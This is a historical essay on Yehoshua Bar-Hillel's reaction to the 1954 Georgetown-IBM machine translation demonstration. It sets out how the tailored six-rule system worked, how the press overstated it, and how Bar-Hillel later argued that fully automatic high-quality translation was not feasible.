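# Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's reaction to the 1954 Georgetown-IBM machine translation demonstration

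## What was shown in New York in January 1954, and what did the press promise?

Machine translation is the use of a computer to translate text from one human language (the source language) into another (the target language). In the early 1950s the few people working on it called it mechanical translation, and hardly anyone else had heard of it. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters, scientists and government officials a computer translating prepared Russian sentences into English. The story ran on front pages the next morning. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, considers the demonstration probably the most influential publicity the field has ever had.

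Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had no part in the project. He was a philosopher and logician who had held the first full-time post in machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), from May 1951 to July 1953. He mentioned the demonstration in print in the spring of 1954, and he later became the field's best-known critic of premature claims. People promised far more than the machine had shown, which matters in judging his reaction.

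### The field before the demonstration

Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation raised the idea of translating by computer in March 1947, the earliest definite mention that Hutchins could find, and his memorandum of July 1949 prompted research. By 1953 nobody had yet run a translation program on a computer. In Britain, Andrew Booth and Richard Richens had simulated one with punched cards. They split words into stems and endings and looked the pieces up in a dictionary. This gave a word-by-word translation, which replaced each source word with one or more dictionary equivalents and took little or no account of grammar. In Los Angeles, Victor Oswald and Stuart Fletcher had written rules for analysing German sentences on a computer there, but had not implemented them. Several researchers expected to need a human pre-editor to tidy the source text or a post-editor to turn the machine's rough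 output into a finished translation.

Bar-Hillel's job at MIT was to survey the small field of machine translation (MT) and bring its people together, though Hutchins points out that MIT had hired him to look into linguistic uses of computers generally. Bar-Hillel later stressed that he "never wrote a program for MT". In June 1952 he convened the first conference on the subject, at MIT. Most of the papers speculated about future methods. Bar-Hillel spoke on idioms and "operational syntax", Erwin Reifler of the University of Washington on post-editing, and Stuart Dodd on a regularised form of English.

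Léon Dostert came to the conference from outside the field. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war, had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials when many thought it unworkable, and now ran Georgetown's Institute of Languages and Linguistics. He arrived a sceptic, and Dostert (1957), in *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research*, recalled that many others had also thought the idea premature, "if not actually fanciful". He left convinced that "it would be more fruitful to make an actual experiment" than to attack a large part of the problem in theory. Macdonald (1954), in *Language Translation by Machine*, a report for the trade magazine Computers and Automation, wrote that the experiment's aim was to "put an end to many hypothetical disputes". Some of those disputes were presumably Bar-Hillel's, since Macdonald named him and Reifler among the scholars whose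 theories and plans had preceded the experiment.

Dostert had known Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM, since the 1930s, and in 1953 the two agreed to collaborate. Cuthbert Hurd directed IBM's side and the mathematician Peter Sheridan wrote the program. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Dostert's institute, devised most of the linguistic scheme. They chose Russian because the US government badly wanted to know what Soviet publications contained.

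### What the machine did

The computer was an IBM 701, a general-purpose machine that took up about as much floor space as a tennis court and cost $500,000. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards in Latin letters. The program had about 2,400 instructions, and the dictionary had 250 entries. Newspapers called these 250 words, but many were only stems or endings.

Each entry held a piece of Russian, one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code selected a rule, and the rules of neighbouring entries checked the second and third. There were six rules, numbered here as in Macdonald. Sheridan's *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701* (1955) lists the same six in a different order.

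- Rule 1 (code 110): if the preceding word carries 21, swap the two words in the output.
- Rule 2 (code 121): check the next entry. If it carries 221, take the first English equivalent; if 222, the second.
- Rule 3 (code 131): check the preceding word. If it carries 23, take the second equivalent and keep the order; if not, take the first and reverse the order.
- Rule 4 (code 141): check the preceding word. If it carries 241, take the first equivalent; if 242, the second.
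- Rule 5 (code 151): check the following word. If it carries 25, take the second equivalent; if not, the first.
- Rule 6 (no code): take the first equivalent and keep the order.

The makers called these the rules of "operational syntax", a term that, according to Hutchins, Bar-Hillel had been the first to use.

One of the sentences the reporters liked best began "Vyelyichyina ugla", which came out as "Magnitude of angle". The stem "ugl-" had two equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and the program had to pick one. These are the relevant entries, the first two from the code table for this sentence and the third from a dictionary extract that Garvin published in 1967:

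| Entry | First equivalent | Second equivalent | First code | Second code | Third code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ugl- | coal | angle | 121 | none | 25 |
| -a | of | (nothing) | 131 | 222 | 25 |
| -ya | of | (nothing) | 131 | 221 | 25 |

The program first split "ugla" into "ugl-" and "-a". The stem's first code, 121, called up rule 2, which checks the second code of the next entry. The next entry was "-a", and its second code was 222. Rule 2 therefore took the second equivalent, "angle". Then came the ending itself. Its first code, 131, called up rule 3, which looked for 23 in the entry before. The stem carried 25, so rule 3 took the first equivalent, "of", and moved it in front: "of angle". Had the word been "uglya", the ending "-ya" would have supplied 221 and the output would have been "of coal". (At one point in his prose Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated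 in January 1954*, swaps 221 and 222, but his table has 222 beside "-a", and so does the one from February 1954.)

Reporters overstated this result when they took it as a machine choosing a meaning from context. Russian has separate words for "angle" and "coal", and they are spelled differently in the form used in these sentences. They became ambiguous only because Garvin cut both back to the same stem, and two whole-word entries would have given the same result without a rule.

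Other rules were useful. IBM's favourite example of rule 1 was "gyeneral mayor", which has to become "major general". The same rule handled "Myedj dobivayut yiz rudi", word for word "copper they-obtain out-of ore". "Myedj" carried the code 21 and "dobivayut" carried 110, so the program swapped them and printed "They obtain copper out of ore". Russian and English word order really do differ here, and the codes handled the difference for iron and starch as well as copper.

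Dostert and Garvin had tested the scheme by hand before Sheridan programmed it. They gave people who knew no Russian a sentence, a set of dictionary cards and the instructions, and after about five minutes each produced the correct English. So the procedure was mechanical, and the 701 carried it out.

### How far the sentences were prepared

Dostert and Garvin picked the sentences in advance and built the dictionary to fit them. They did not hide this, and Macdonald wrote in February that the Russian input consisted of sentences "staying within the vocabulary and the linguistic constructions planned for". IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), put the number of sentences at more than sixty. Hutchins combines several sources to reconstruct 61, not counting small variants. Newspapers and magazines together recorded only twelve, and he wonders whether something cut the session short.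 The machine did shut itself down twice during the demonstration because of random errors, according to Ubell (1954), in *It's all done by machine*, the New York Herald Tribune's front-page report. Sheridan later gave the total as 200 sentences. That is more likely a running total for the project, since a February wire story in the Globe and Mail, *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954), describes the machine as "eventually" reaching 200.

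The selected sentences left out much of ordinary Russian. Hutchins's list of omissions comes largely from Michael Zarechnak, who later joined the Georgetown group. There were no questions, no negatives and no sentences with coordinate or subordinate clauses. Nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so a program translating it into English has to decide where to put "a" and "the". Garvin limited this problem by choosing sentences that needed very few articles in English. He avoided most problems with Russian verbs by entering each verb form whole. No entry identified its word as a noun, verb or adjective, and no rule depended on much beyond the neighbouring word.

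Most of the sentences were monotonous statements about chemistry, such as "They prepare TNT", "Starch is produced out of potatoes" and "Iron is obtained out of ore". Hutchins thinks these had some generality. Their patterns had slots that a bigger dictionary would have filled with other substances. If the dictionary had included the Russian for zinc, coded like copper, the program would have printed "They obtain zinc out of ore" with no new rule. But it would have handled only chemistry written in those few patterns, and chemists use many others.

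Reporters preferred the sentences on politics, law and military affairs, which were the most heavily tailored. The verb "yavlyayetsya" is one of only two in the set that Hutchins counts as truly ambiguous. Its two equivalents were "appears" and "constitutes", and rule 4 chose between them by checking the code of the preceding word. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code 241, which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". He gave "understanding" the code 242, which produced "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions". Only the sentences these words had to appear in justified their codes, so the system would have mistranslated any sentence in which "Vladimir" came before the verb in its other sense.

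In a sentence on the science of oxygen compounds, the program produced "constitutes" from a code on "compounds", the nearest noun, although the subject of the verb is "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". He is harsher about the gunnery term "angle of site", calling its treatment "excessively complex, arbitrary and contrived". The word for "target" had to be left out of the English, and several codes served only to omit it.

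Members of the Georgetown group always denied that the demonstration was a fake, arguing that the program ran and produced its translations from linguistic rules. Hutchins accepts that defence for the chemistry sentences but rejects it for the rest, whose codes he thinks Garvin designed for this one occasion. That seems about right. The computation was genuine, but the impressive sentences were the weakest evidence of what the program could do with a text its makers had not seen.

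### What IBM announced and what the newspapers added

IBM wrote its press release in the breathless style of the period, describing a giant "brain" and a girl who did not understand a word of Russian, and called the result "an unqualified success". Dostert made the best-remembered forecast, but he hedged it. He predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic conversion of meaning in "important functional areas of several languages" might "well be an accomplished fact". "Functional areas" meant technical fields. Dostert assumed that researchers would start with a separate dictionary for each field and reach everyday language later. He also told the audience that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one, and he called the experiment "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights.

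But some of the exaggeration came from IBM itself. In its press release, IBM credited the 701 with a "breakneck speed" of two and a half lines per second. That was the rated speed of the printer, 150 lines a minute; later in the same release, IBM gave the translation rate as one sentence every six or seven seconds. Newspapers picked up the faster figure. In the Christian Science Monitor, *Robot translates nimbly* (Kenny, 1954) reported that the machine translated about two lines a second, and in the Washington paper, *'Robot Brain' Translates Russian into King's English* (Gabbett, 1954) repeated both the number and the word "breakneck". IBM also wrote that a handful of men had worked on the problem for "almost a decade" without practical results, although Weaver had first raised it less than seven years earlier.

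Journalists heard further forecasts at the demonstration. Ubell reported Dostert's estimate that 100 rules would govern 20,000 words "for free translation". Hutchins treats this as an answer to reporters because he does not find it in the release, but the release does attribute to Dostert an estimate of up to one hundred "rule-tags" for scientific and technical literature in general. Only the figure of 20,000 words is new. It is unclear what the hundred rules were supposed to cover. In Macdonald's version, they might be enough for any Russian sentence. Sheridan told a wire service in February that a single area of technical literature would need 60 to 100 rules and a dictionary of 60,000 entries. None of these estimates came with a derivation, and six rules fitted to sixty sentences gave little basis for extrapolation.

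Hurd told the New York Times that IBM would now design a machine specifically for translating. According to the newspaper's report, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), the machine would arrive in three to five years, by which time the Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic part. Dostert predicted that machines able to read a printed page, which would replace the punched cards, would also take three to five years.

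Hurd also said that the 701's memory could hold roughly a million five-letter words, and Plumb wrote of "no foreseeable limits" to the vocabulary. The dictionary was stored on magnetic drums with room for 8,192 machine words, and according to Macdonald its 250 entries took up 6,000 of them. Hurd was presumably counting other storage, such as tape. Sheridan, who had written the program, told the wire service that the 701 could learn roughly 500 words and that further work would need a different machine.

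The largest promise in the newspapers was that such machines would soon translate all languages. Kenny wrote that IBM and Georgetown expected a number of "brains" to be doing so "with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years, and Ubell reported much the same as a hope the scientists had expressed. The press release refers only to "several languages", but two reporters on different papers attributed the wider claim to the organisers, so someone may well have made it aloud. Ubell also printed a more famous prediction, without naming a speaker, that the machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", choosing the right senses of "taxi" and "apron". No other newspaper had it, and Hutchins concludes that it was probably Ubell's own idea.

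As the story spread, reports tended to omit the qualifications. *Language Machine Demonstration* (1954), a five-sentence report in The Times of London, included the claim that there was "no practical limit" to the words or languages the machine could handle. By 1 March, the Financial Times' *The Electronic Translator* (1954) was reporting hopes that a multilingual translator for businessmen and scientists would "really have arrived" by 1958. Some journals did little reporting of their own. *Electronic Translation* (1954), in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, followed IBM's press release almost word for word.

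The press also published doubts that January. *Electronic Linguistics* (1954), an editorial in the New York Herald Tribune, had compared the machine to Gutenberg's press, and the linguist Mario Pei wrote in to object. In *A Word on Languages* (1954), he complained that the gadget showed promise of translating "very, very simple sentences of half a dozen words". Pei had a stake in the matter, since he wanted schools to teach a constructed international language, but his description was fair. The Christian Science Monitor followed Kenny's report with an editorial that contrasted the machine's 250 words with the several hundred thousand in a language, and wondered whether the results might be as stiff as the starch mentioned in one of the sample sentences.

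The news magazines were even more cautious. Newsweek's *The Bilingual Machine* (1954) reported that the sentences were "selected", that idioms and words with unrelated meanings were major obstacles, and that specialists had found the 701 disappointingly slow. Science News Letter's *Language Translation By Electronic "Brain"* (1954), published on 23 January, was the most cautious. It reported that many computer specialists saw no practical value in electronic translation until machines could read print. Many scientists, it added, thought it would be a long time before a machine replaced a human translator, because of the number of words with more than one meaning and the differences in grammar between languages. Macdonald thought the trial was a success and full of promise, but he ended his article by warning that "a vast amount of work" remained.

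Hutchins adds that many people already working on machine translation first learned of Dostert's project from these newspaper stories.

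## What did Bar-Hillel say about the demonstration at the time?

Bar-Hillel had left MIT six months before the January demonstration, and he may well have been one of the researchers who learned of it from a newspaper. In 1954 he published two sentences about it at the end of a reference note, and passed no judgement in either. They appear to be all he published about it in 1954 or 1955. But he had been writing since 1951 about what a translating machine could do, so the demonstration can at least be compared with what he had asked for.

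### What he already believed

Bar-Hillel argued in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951) that a machine working without human help could translate only inaccurately, because nobody knew how to make it choose between the meanings of a word. One way was to give it figures for how often words occur next to each other. But German has more than a million words in use, so the pairs alone would run into billions, and no linguist had such figures. The other was to build a machine that could learn, but engineers had barely started on those. He concluded that accurate, fully automatic translation could not be achieved in the foreseeable future. He also thought this conclusion had put off too many people, who failed to see that less ambitious aims were still worth pursuing.

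Bar-Hillel himself wanted to divide the work of translation, with the machine handling the grammar. It would split each word into a stem and its grammatical form, group the words into phrases and rearrange them in English order. For this it needed an operational syntax, by which he meant a fixed sequence of instructions for analysing any sentence of a language. No language had one that was close to complete. Linguists had described many languages in detail, but he thought this did not give them a method for analysing sentences, just as knowing the properties of every chemical substance does not tell a student how to analyse an unknown mixture.

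The post-editor would then choose between the remaining meanings and smooth the style. Bar-Hillel wanted the human at this end because people who knew both languages were scarce, and his post-editor had to know only English and the subject. Reifler had given up on post-editors because they would face too many choices. If a German sentence has 25 words and each has two English equivalents, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible English sentences. Bar-Hillel reported that he had tried the task and found it rather easy, assuming that a machine had already dealt with the grammar and word order. He explained this with a study by Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation, who had found that two words on each side of an ambiguous word clarify its meaning almost as well as the whole sentence does. Hutchins, in *Looking back to 1952*, thinks Bar-Hillel was too optimistic, since post-editors have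 turned out to need the original text to produce good translations.

Bar-Hillel saw little value in small vocabularies. He accepted that 10,000 well-chosen words would cover more than 90 per cent of an average German text, but the missing words would be the rare ones, which are the hardest to guess and carry the most information. He was more hopeful about restricted languages, such as the codes that pilots and meteorologists use, because a machine could translate whole sentence patterns and the theoretical difficulties were "clearly less formidable". The chemistry sentences in the New York demonstration used only a handful of patterns and were closer to this easier case than to ordinary Russian, though he did not draw the comparison in 1954. He wrote in the survey that it was time to start experiments and that existing computers would do for preliminary work.

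His irritation with enthusiasts also predated the demonstration. Opening the MIT conference in June 1952, Bar-Hillel (1952), in *Mechanical Translation*, promised to prove that the task was not easy, despite what "many enthusiasts of the forthcoming electronic age" believed and led others to believe. He said that machine translation "means no more than mechanical aids to translation". He allowed that a machine might be able to produce a single translation of almost every sentence if the subject of the text was narrow enough, though he doubted that the experts agreed on this. Dostert and Garvin later produced single translations by restricting the input much further, to a set of chosen sentences.

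The following year, in *Machine Translation*, an article for Computers and Automation, Bar-Hillel (1953) called fully automatic, high-accuracy translation "out of the question in the near future". He thought it would require storage for trillions of bits, a machine that could learn, or some combination of the two. In another 1953 article, which Nirenburg (1995) quotes, he wrote that if any step in a translation program depended on understanding the text, the operation would "come to a full stop". Yet he was convinced that the field would see "substantial achievements" within a decade at most. His timetable was not far from Dostert's estimate of five, perhaps three, years, but they disagreed about whether the machine would need a human partner.

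Bar-Hillel's 1953 article ended with an annotated bibliography in which he freely criticized other researchers' claims. Oswald and Richard Lawson of the University of California had written that the major linguistic problems of practical machine translation could now be regarded as solved. Bar-Hillel replied that this was "not completely borne out by the presented facts". He also found Booth and Richens too optimistic about word-by-word translation and Oswald too pessimistic about it.

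### The note in American Scientist

Bar-Hillel had a good opportunity to comment on the Georgetown demonstration in the spring of 1954, when he set out the problems of the field for the general scientific readers of American Scientist in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954). He did not mention the demonstration in the body of the article. Near the end, he remarked that the literature was still very small and referred readers to note 10, where he listed an article by Oswald and Fletcher and a talk about a machine for reading print. He added in the note that the New York Times of 4 January had reported a public demonstration at IBM's headquarters, in which an electronic calculator translated "several selected Russian sentences" into English.

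His date of 4 January is wrong, since the demonstration took place on the 7th and the newspaper reported it on the 8th. He also described the calculator as "the result of cooperative research" by IBM and Georgetown, but the 701 was an existing IBM product, and the two had cooperated on the dictionary, the rules and the program. His "several" understates the number of sentences, which IBM put at more than sixty. These look like the mistakes of someone working from memory or from a secondhand account.

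The word "selected" is accurate, and Bar-Hillel may have meant it as a mild warning that the makers had chosen what their machine would translate, which Newsweek and Macdonald had already reported. He did not call the demonstration premature, misleading or impressive. His silence does not necessarily imply disapproval, even though he had commented freely the year before, because he did not comment on the other two items in note 10 either. The note shows that he knew about the demonstration and knew that someone had picked the sentences, but it does not show what he thought of it.

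He probably added these sentences to an article he had already finished, though this is an inference from several details. All the translating machines in the body of the article are hypothetical, even where a working program would have been an obvious example. The notes run in order from 1 to 10, except that he also cites note 10 on the third page, before note 1, as if someone had inserted the reference after numbering the rest. The reference list cites the first issue of a new journal from MIT, dated March 1954, so someone must have revised the list early that year. *About This New Publication* (1954), the editorial in that issue of *Mechanical Translation*, introduced a bibliography that lists Bar-Hillel's article as scheduled for April. A former colleague at MIT could have added the sentences for him, but the mistake in the date was more likely his own, because the MIT bibliography dates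 the New York Times report correctly.

If he did finish the body of the article before January, nothing in it is a reply to the Georgetown demonstration, although two passages read very much like one.

### His standard of proof

In one of them he said that only "a satisfactory translation of a lengthy article by an honest man-machine partnership" would really convince a skeptic. The partnership also had to save human working time or make do with less skilled people. He was prepared to let the machine cost more than a translator at first, provided there were reasonable prospects of improvement.

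The January demonstration did not come close to this. The 701 translated separate sentences, most of them very short, and its makers had no human translator's hours to compare it with. By an "honest" partnership, Bar-Hillel presumably meant one in which the machine did a real share of the work. His earlier articles suggest that he didn't intend the word as an accusation, since he had warned in 1951 and again in 1953 that a partnership with a bilingual editor would be trivial if the editor did too much of the work.

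The New York demonstration used no human partner, which Dostert counted in its favour. Hutchins quotes his 1955 claim that "the necessity of pre- and post-editing has not been verified". The claim contradicted Bar-Hillel's main practical conclusion, but a few dozen sentences tailored to the system were poor evidence for it. Hutchins finds little foundation for the claim and notes that it has since held only for very restricted subjects, such as weather reports.

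The other passage concerns misprints and unfamiliar typefaces, which can make a machine fail although a human reader hardly notices them. Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine outdoes the human brain only when situations are naturally simple "or are artificially arranged to be so". His words could also describe the January demonstration, where the makers had arranged nearly everything. He did not mean them as a complaint, since in the next sentence he called it fortunate that so much of translation was already simple or could be made simple. His own plan included artificial arrangement, such as a specialised dictionary that gives one meaning for a word instead of four.

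### Columns of words and finished sentences

The output he expected from a machine looked nothing like the sentences in the newspapers. His main example was a German sentence about microscopes. He supposed that the machine had already analysed the grammar and put the words into English order, and then he wrote out what it would print. These are the columns for the first seven words, under the German stems and without his grammatical codes:

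| Die | Vergrösserung | kann | nicht | werd- | gesteigert | beliebig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | increase | can | not | be | raised | any |
| | enlargement | may | | | increased | whatever |
| | augmentation | | | | enhanced | optional |
| | magnification | | | | auctioned | arbitrary |
| | exaggeration | | | | | at pleasure |
| | | | | | | at will |

Even this fragment allows 240 combinations. Further on, "auf Grund" ("because of") produced a column of ten nouns for "Grund", including "sediment" and "estate". Bar-Hillel still saw no difficulty in getting from the columns to "The magnification, however, cannot be increased indefinitely" and the rest of the sentence, but he advised the post-editor that almost any preposition might have to be replaced by almost any other.

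In New York, the 701 printed one English sentence for each Russian one, which an ordinary reader could take as a finished translation. It never had to choose between more than two English equivalents for a word, whereas Bar-Hillel's machine had to offer many of the translations a German dictionary gives. His example is therefore more realistic about ambiguity, but he too chose his sentence, and he worked out the output by hand.

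He also took seriously the risk that a finished sentence could make sense but have the wrong meaning, with nothing in the context to reveal the mistake. He called such output "outright dangerous". Gibberish did not worry him much, because the post-editor would notice it and could ask a bilingual colleague. Hutchins traces Bar-Hillel's fear of misleading output to a paper on idioms he gave at the 1952 conference, and adds that the danger has proved smaller in practice than Bar-Hillel imagined. Columns at least let a reader see which other meanings were possible, which a single fluent sentence from the 701 did not.

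Even so, Bar-Hillel was not pessimistic about machine translation in 1954. His answer to whether an automaton could remove grammatical ambiguities and rearrange a sentence was "a very definite Yes", and he foresaw no very serious obstacle to writing the grammar it would need. Citing Kenneth Harper of the University of California, he put the vocabulary for Russian mathematical papers at some 3,000 entries, which was twelve times the size of the Georgetown dictionary but still attainable. For some pairs of languages and some restricted fields, he considered translation by a machine and a post-editor already practically feasible. He also expected computer time to become cheaper as human time became more expensive, and he ended by hoping that machines would take over the dull, routine part of translation.

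### Time's version

Many more people must have read about Bar-Hillel's article than read it. Time's *Translation Trouble* (5 April 1954) began by stating that a few attempts at a translating machine had produced only "a few words of artificial baby talk", and then summarised his article. The phrase is Time's and does not appear in what he wrote. Time did not name Georgetown or IBM, but theirs was the only translation program known to have run on a computer, so it was presumably the main target. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that Bar-Hillel had dismissed the January demonstration as baby talk.

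The summary also made him sound more pessimistic than he was. One of his examples was "Paul gibt Trunkenheit vor", which means that Paul is pretending to be drunk. The prefix of the verb "vorgeben" moves to the end of the sentence, so a word-by-word translation gives "Paul gives drunkenness before". According to Time, his only solution was to make Germans write in an "operational syntax" that would not confuse the machine. He had in fact proposed that the machine follow the operational syntax and put the prefix back on the verb, so that Germans could go on writing as they liked. Time ended with his remark about artificially arranged situations, which it said he "admits rather sadly", and left out his next sentence, which begins with "Fortunately".

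The report remained associated with him for a while. In *Mechanical Translation*, a 1955 survey for the journal Science, Ornstein introduced him as a mathematician whose articles had received considerable space in Time. Ornstein described the demonstration at length and warned that the publicity had made the problem look largely solved, but he did not report any opinion from Bar-Hillel about the demonstration.

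### How other researchers took it

Other research groups did object. Hutchins writes that they considered the publicity premature. By his account, they disliked that Georgetown and IBM had announced research through the newspapers, had shown an obviously incomplete system that was not even a prototype, and had passed off as translations sentences that could only have been stored whole in the computer's memory. The last charge goes too far if meant literally, because the program assembled its sentences from separate dictionary entries.

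Hutchins names none of the objectors, so we can't tell whether Bar-Hillel was among them. The first two complaints would be consistent with his 1952 warning against enthusiasts, but that is a guess about his temperament. He had also moved to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and no longer belonged to any of the American groups.

The reaction of his former colleagues is easier to document. William Locke and Victor Yngve of MIT started the journal Mechanical Translation that March. Hutchins connects the decision with their surprise at the news from New York, which had convinced them that personal contacts no longer kept researchers informed. In the first editorial, Yngve called the hope that machines might help with translation, or even do all of it, a dream of great promise. "Today it is still a dream," he wrote, two months after the 701 had translated Russian in front of the press. But the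 bibliography in the same issue lists the demonstration without criticism, as a news release with technical reports to follow.

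## How did he later judge demonstrations and promises?

In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), an essay for the Times Literary Supplement, Bar-Hillel wrote that a "highly publicized demonstration" in the United States had proved nothing "to the small group of experts" but had brought machine translation into the limelight and made it a matter of international prestige. He named neither Georgetown nor IBM, but he placed the event two years after work done in 1952, so he almost certainly meant their January 1954 demonstration.

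By then he was well known as a critic of the field, mainly for a report of 1959 and a survey of 1960. In both he attacked in some detail a Georgetown demonstration that was later than the 1954 one and by different people.

### His remarks on January 1954

By "proving nothing", Bar-Hillel probably meant that the experts learned nothing new from the 701's sentences. He need not have thought the demonstration a fraud. Just before that sentence, he wrote that by 1952 people simulating a machine by hand had produced word-by-word translations from Russian that a specialist could understand with some effort. His judgment seems fair. Dostert had preferred an actual experiment to more theory, but he and Garvin chose sentences that avoided most of the problems of ambiguity and grammar that made ordinary text hard to translate.

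His other remarks from these years are historical. In the 1959 report and again in a footnote to the 1960 survey, he listed organisations that had worked on translation and mentioned, without giving an opinion, that IBM had helped to prepare the "well-known GU [Georgetown University] demonstration". Elsewhere in the survey he called it "likely" that the demonstration had stirred up the Soviet government's interest.

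He dropped the caution in July 1962, when he lectured at a NATO summer school in Venice. In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, he said that the Russian government had awakened "from its dogmatic slumber to the tune of" the Georgetown demonstration. He said structural linguistics, which Soviet authorities had condemned as bourgeois, then gained high prestige "within a few weeks". He cited no evidence for this. In the survey he had dated active Soviet research on translation from January 1955, a year after the demonstration, and he knew the Soviet work only from English translations and colleagues' reports. The influence is plausible, but the "few weeks" seem exaggerated for effect.

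### The illusion of a system around the corner

Bar-Hillel had returned to the subject in the autumn of 1958, when he visited nearly all the major American research centres. He reported his findings to the US Office of Naval Research in *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959) and expanded them, with a section on the Soviet groups, into *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). He estimated that world spending on machine translation research had grown from little more than $10,000 in 1952 to about $3 million in 1958.

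He thought most of this money had gone to people with the wrong aim. He called that aim fully automatic high-quality translation, or FAHQT, meaning output as good as an experienced human translator's, produced without human help. Early progress had persuaded many sceptics that machine translation was not "just a wild idea", but it had also given many researchers what he called the illusion that a working system was just around the corner.

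He gave two causes. Researchers had solved many problems quickly without sufficiently realising that these were the simplest ones. They had also produced simulated translations from Russian, German and French that an intelligent expert could often understand and use, so they underestimated how far such output was from a proper translation.

He did not list the January demonstration as a cause. He wrote "among other causes", so he may have thought that it contributed, but both the causes he named came from the research itself, and the illusion he described was the researchers' own. At the end of the survey he traced the pioneers' hopes to "spectacular initial successes" seven or eight years earlier, in 1951 or 1952, before the demonstration. He had shared some of those hopes, and in the 1962 essay he wrote that "many of us" had held them.

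Bar-Hillel's paper *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, attached to the 1959 report, uses arithmetic to explain why early success was misleading. If each word of a twenty-word Russian sentence has two English renderings, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible translations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 3^4, or 81, remain. That reduction makes the job look nearly finished, although a fifth of the words, the difficult ones, are still undecided.

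Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "80 per cent fallacy", a name he borrowed. He expected the last 20 per cent to take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few per cent to remain permanently unachievable. He also estimated that no existing method could reduce the number of undecided words in such a sentence below five or six without seriously endangering quality. He admitted stating this "rather dogmatically", and he gave no measurements.

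### Lukjanow's demonstration

By 1958 Dostert's group at Georgetown was the largest in the United States and had split into four subgroups. Ariadne Lukjanow led one that translated Russian chemistry texts by a method called code matching. The subgroup sorted every Russian word in the texts it had analysed into about 300 classes of meaning, and it claimed its program could give a single, adequate translation of a chemical text. According to Bar-Hillel's report, it also claimed fully automatic, high-quality translation (FAHQT) was attainable in the near future.

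He was not persuaded, and he described a recent demonstration to explain why. The machine had translated mostly material that the subgroup had already "lexically abstracted" and "structurally programmed". He did not define these terms, but presumably they meant that the words were already in the dictionary and the program already had instructions for the sentence structures. When the machine received a text that had only been lexically abstracted, its output was far from high quality and sometimes not even grammatical.

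A reader could still follow most of the output of Lukjanow's program, but Bar-Hillel gave the program little credit for that, because the sample happened to contain none of the constructions that spoil a word-by-word translation. He added in the survey that good word-by-word output is hardly ever wrong, since it leaves most decisions to the post-editor, whereas Lukjanow's program had made one or two rather serious errors.

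Bar-Hillel learned of the errors secondhand, from someone who had compared the output with the original. He had not attended the demonstration and knew little Russian. He mentioned his poor Russian in 1959 but did not disclose his absence until 1960. He quoted none of the output, so readers have to trust his informant.

His criticism did not depend on the informant alone, because he also set out how anyone could check such a claim. In principle, he wrote, there were only two ways:

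- An outside body chooses a large and varied set of texts from the field in question. The machine translates them, and someone carefully compares the results with the work of a qualified human translator.
- The researchers publish the whole program.

Lukjanow's subgroup had done neither. Bar-Hillel knew of only one document by her that outsiders could get, thirteen pages long and "not very revealing".

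He did not apply these tests to the January demonstration, but it could not have passed the first, because Dostert and Garvin chose their own sentences. They did better than Lukjanow on the second, because they and IBM allowed the six rules to be published within weeks, so a reader could work through some of the sentences by hand.

Bar-Hillel also offered to find Russian sentences that the program would turn into gibberish or into something meaningful but wrong. He would make them up or, if anyone thought that unfair, take them from printed texts. In 1959 he promised to produce such a sentence from a chemical text within a week of receiving all the details of the procedure. In 1960 he wrote instead that anyone who took the trouble could do it within a week of publication. One such sentence would have refuted a claim that the program translated every sentence correctly, but he could not name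 one because Lukjanow had not released the details.

Her claims had grown by April 1959, when she told the American Chemical Society that her subgroup had translated a random article with no advance preparation. According to a newspaper report that Bar-Hillel quoted in a footnote, she said this proved that machine translation was "no longer a theory but an accomplished fact". Dostert had also used the phrase "accomplished fact" in his January 1954 forecast. Bar-Hillel remarked only that it would be interesting to see the full report on the experiment.

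### His praise for Georgetown

Bar-Hillel was ready to believe that Lukjanow had found valid ways of mechanising part of the job, or of producing low-quality translations automatically. In that case, he wrote, her secrecy had wasted a great deal of other groups' time and money. In the 1959 report, he guessed that at least half of the current research effort in the United States was going into repeating known results or old failures. He proposed month-long seminars where the groups would share what they knew and programmers with a computer would check any claim to have solved a problem. He also listed MIT, his old employer, among the groups that did not share enough.

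Bar-Hillel liked much of what the rest of Georgetown was doing. Garvin, who had written the linguistic rules for the January demonstration, now worked only on the grammatical analysis of Russian, and his method seemed to work well for a large class of sentences. Michael Zarechnak's subgroup made more modest claims, planned to use a post-editor and let visitors look at its program. Bar-Hillel found much of its work "well-founded" and full of solid achievements. A. F. R. Brown was translating French sentence by sentence, solving problems as they turned up. Bar-Hillel considered this wasteful but had heard that Brown did it with great ingenuity.

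Bar-Hillel advised every newcomer to study Georgetown's work, including its failures, because no other group in America or England had worked as broadly. He clearly had no general grudge against Dostert's group.

### Smooth output that is sometimes wrong

Several groups had given up on perfect automatic translation and were aiming for output that read smoothly and was right about 95 per cent of the time. They could get it by printing the most frequent English equivalent whenever a word remained ambiguous, or by using rules that usually held. Bar-Hillel considered this worse than rough output because it presented low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise", and readers might act on a mistranslation.

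Bar-Hillel wanted the machine to print several renderings, or something ungrammatical, whenever it could not determine the correct one. When it printed a single grammatical sentence, readers should be able to trust it about as much as a qualified translator's. He had turned the fear he expressed in 1954 into a rule for designers, but he still gave no example of anyone misled in practice.

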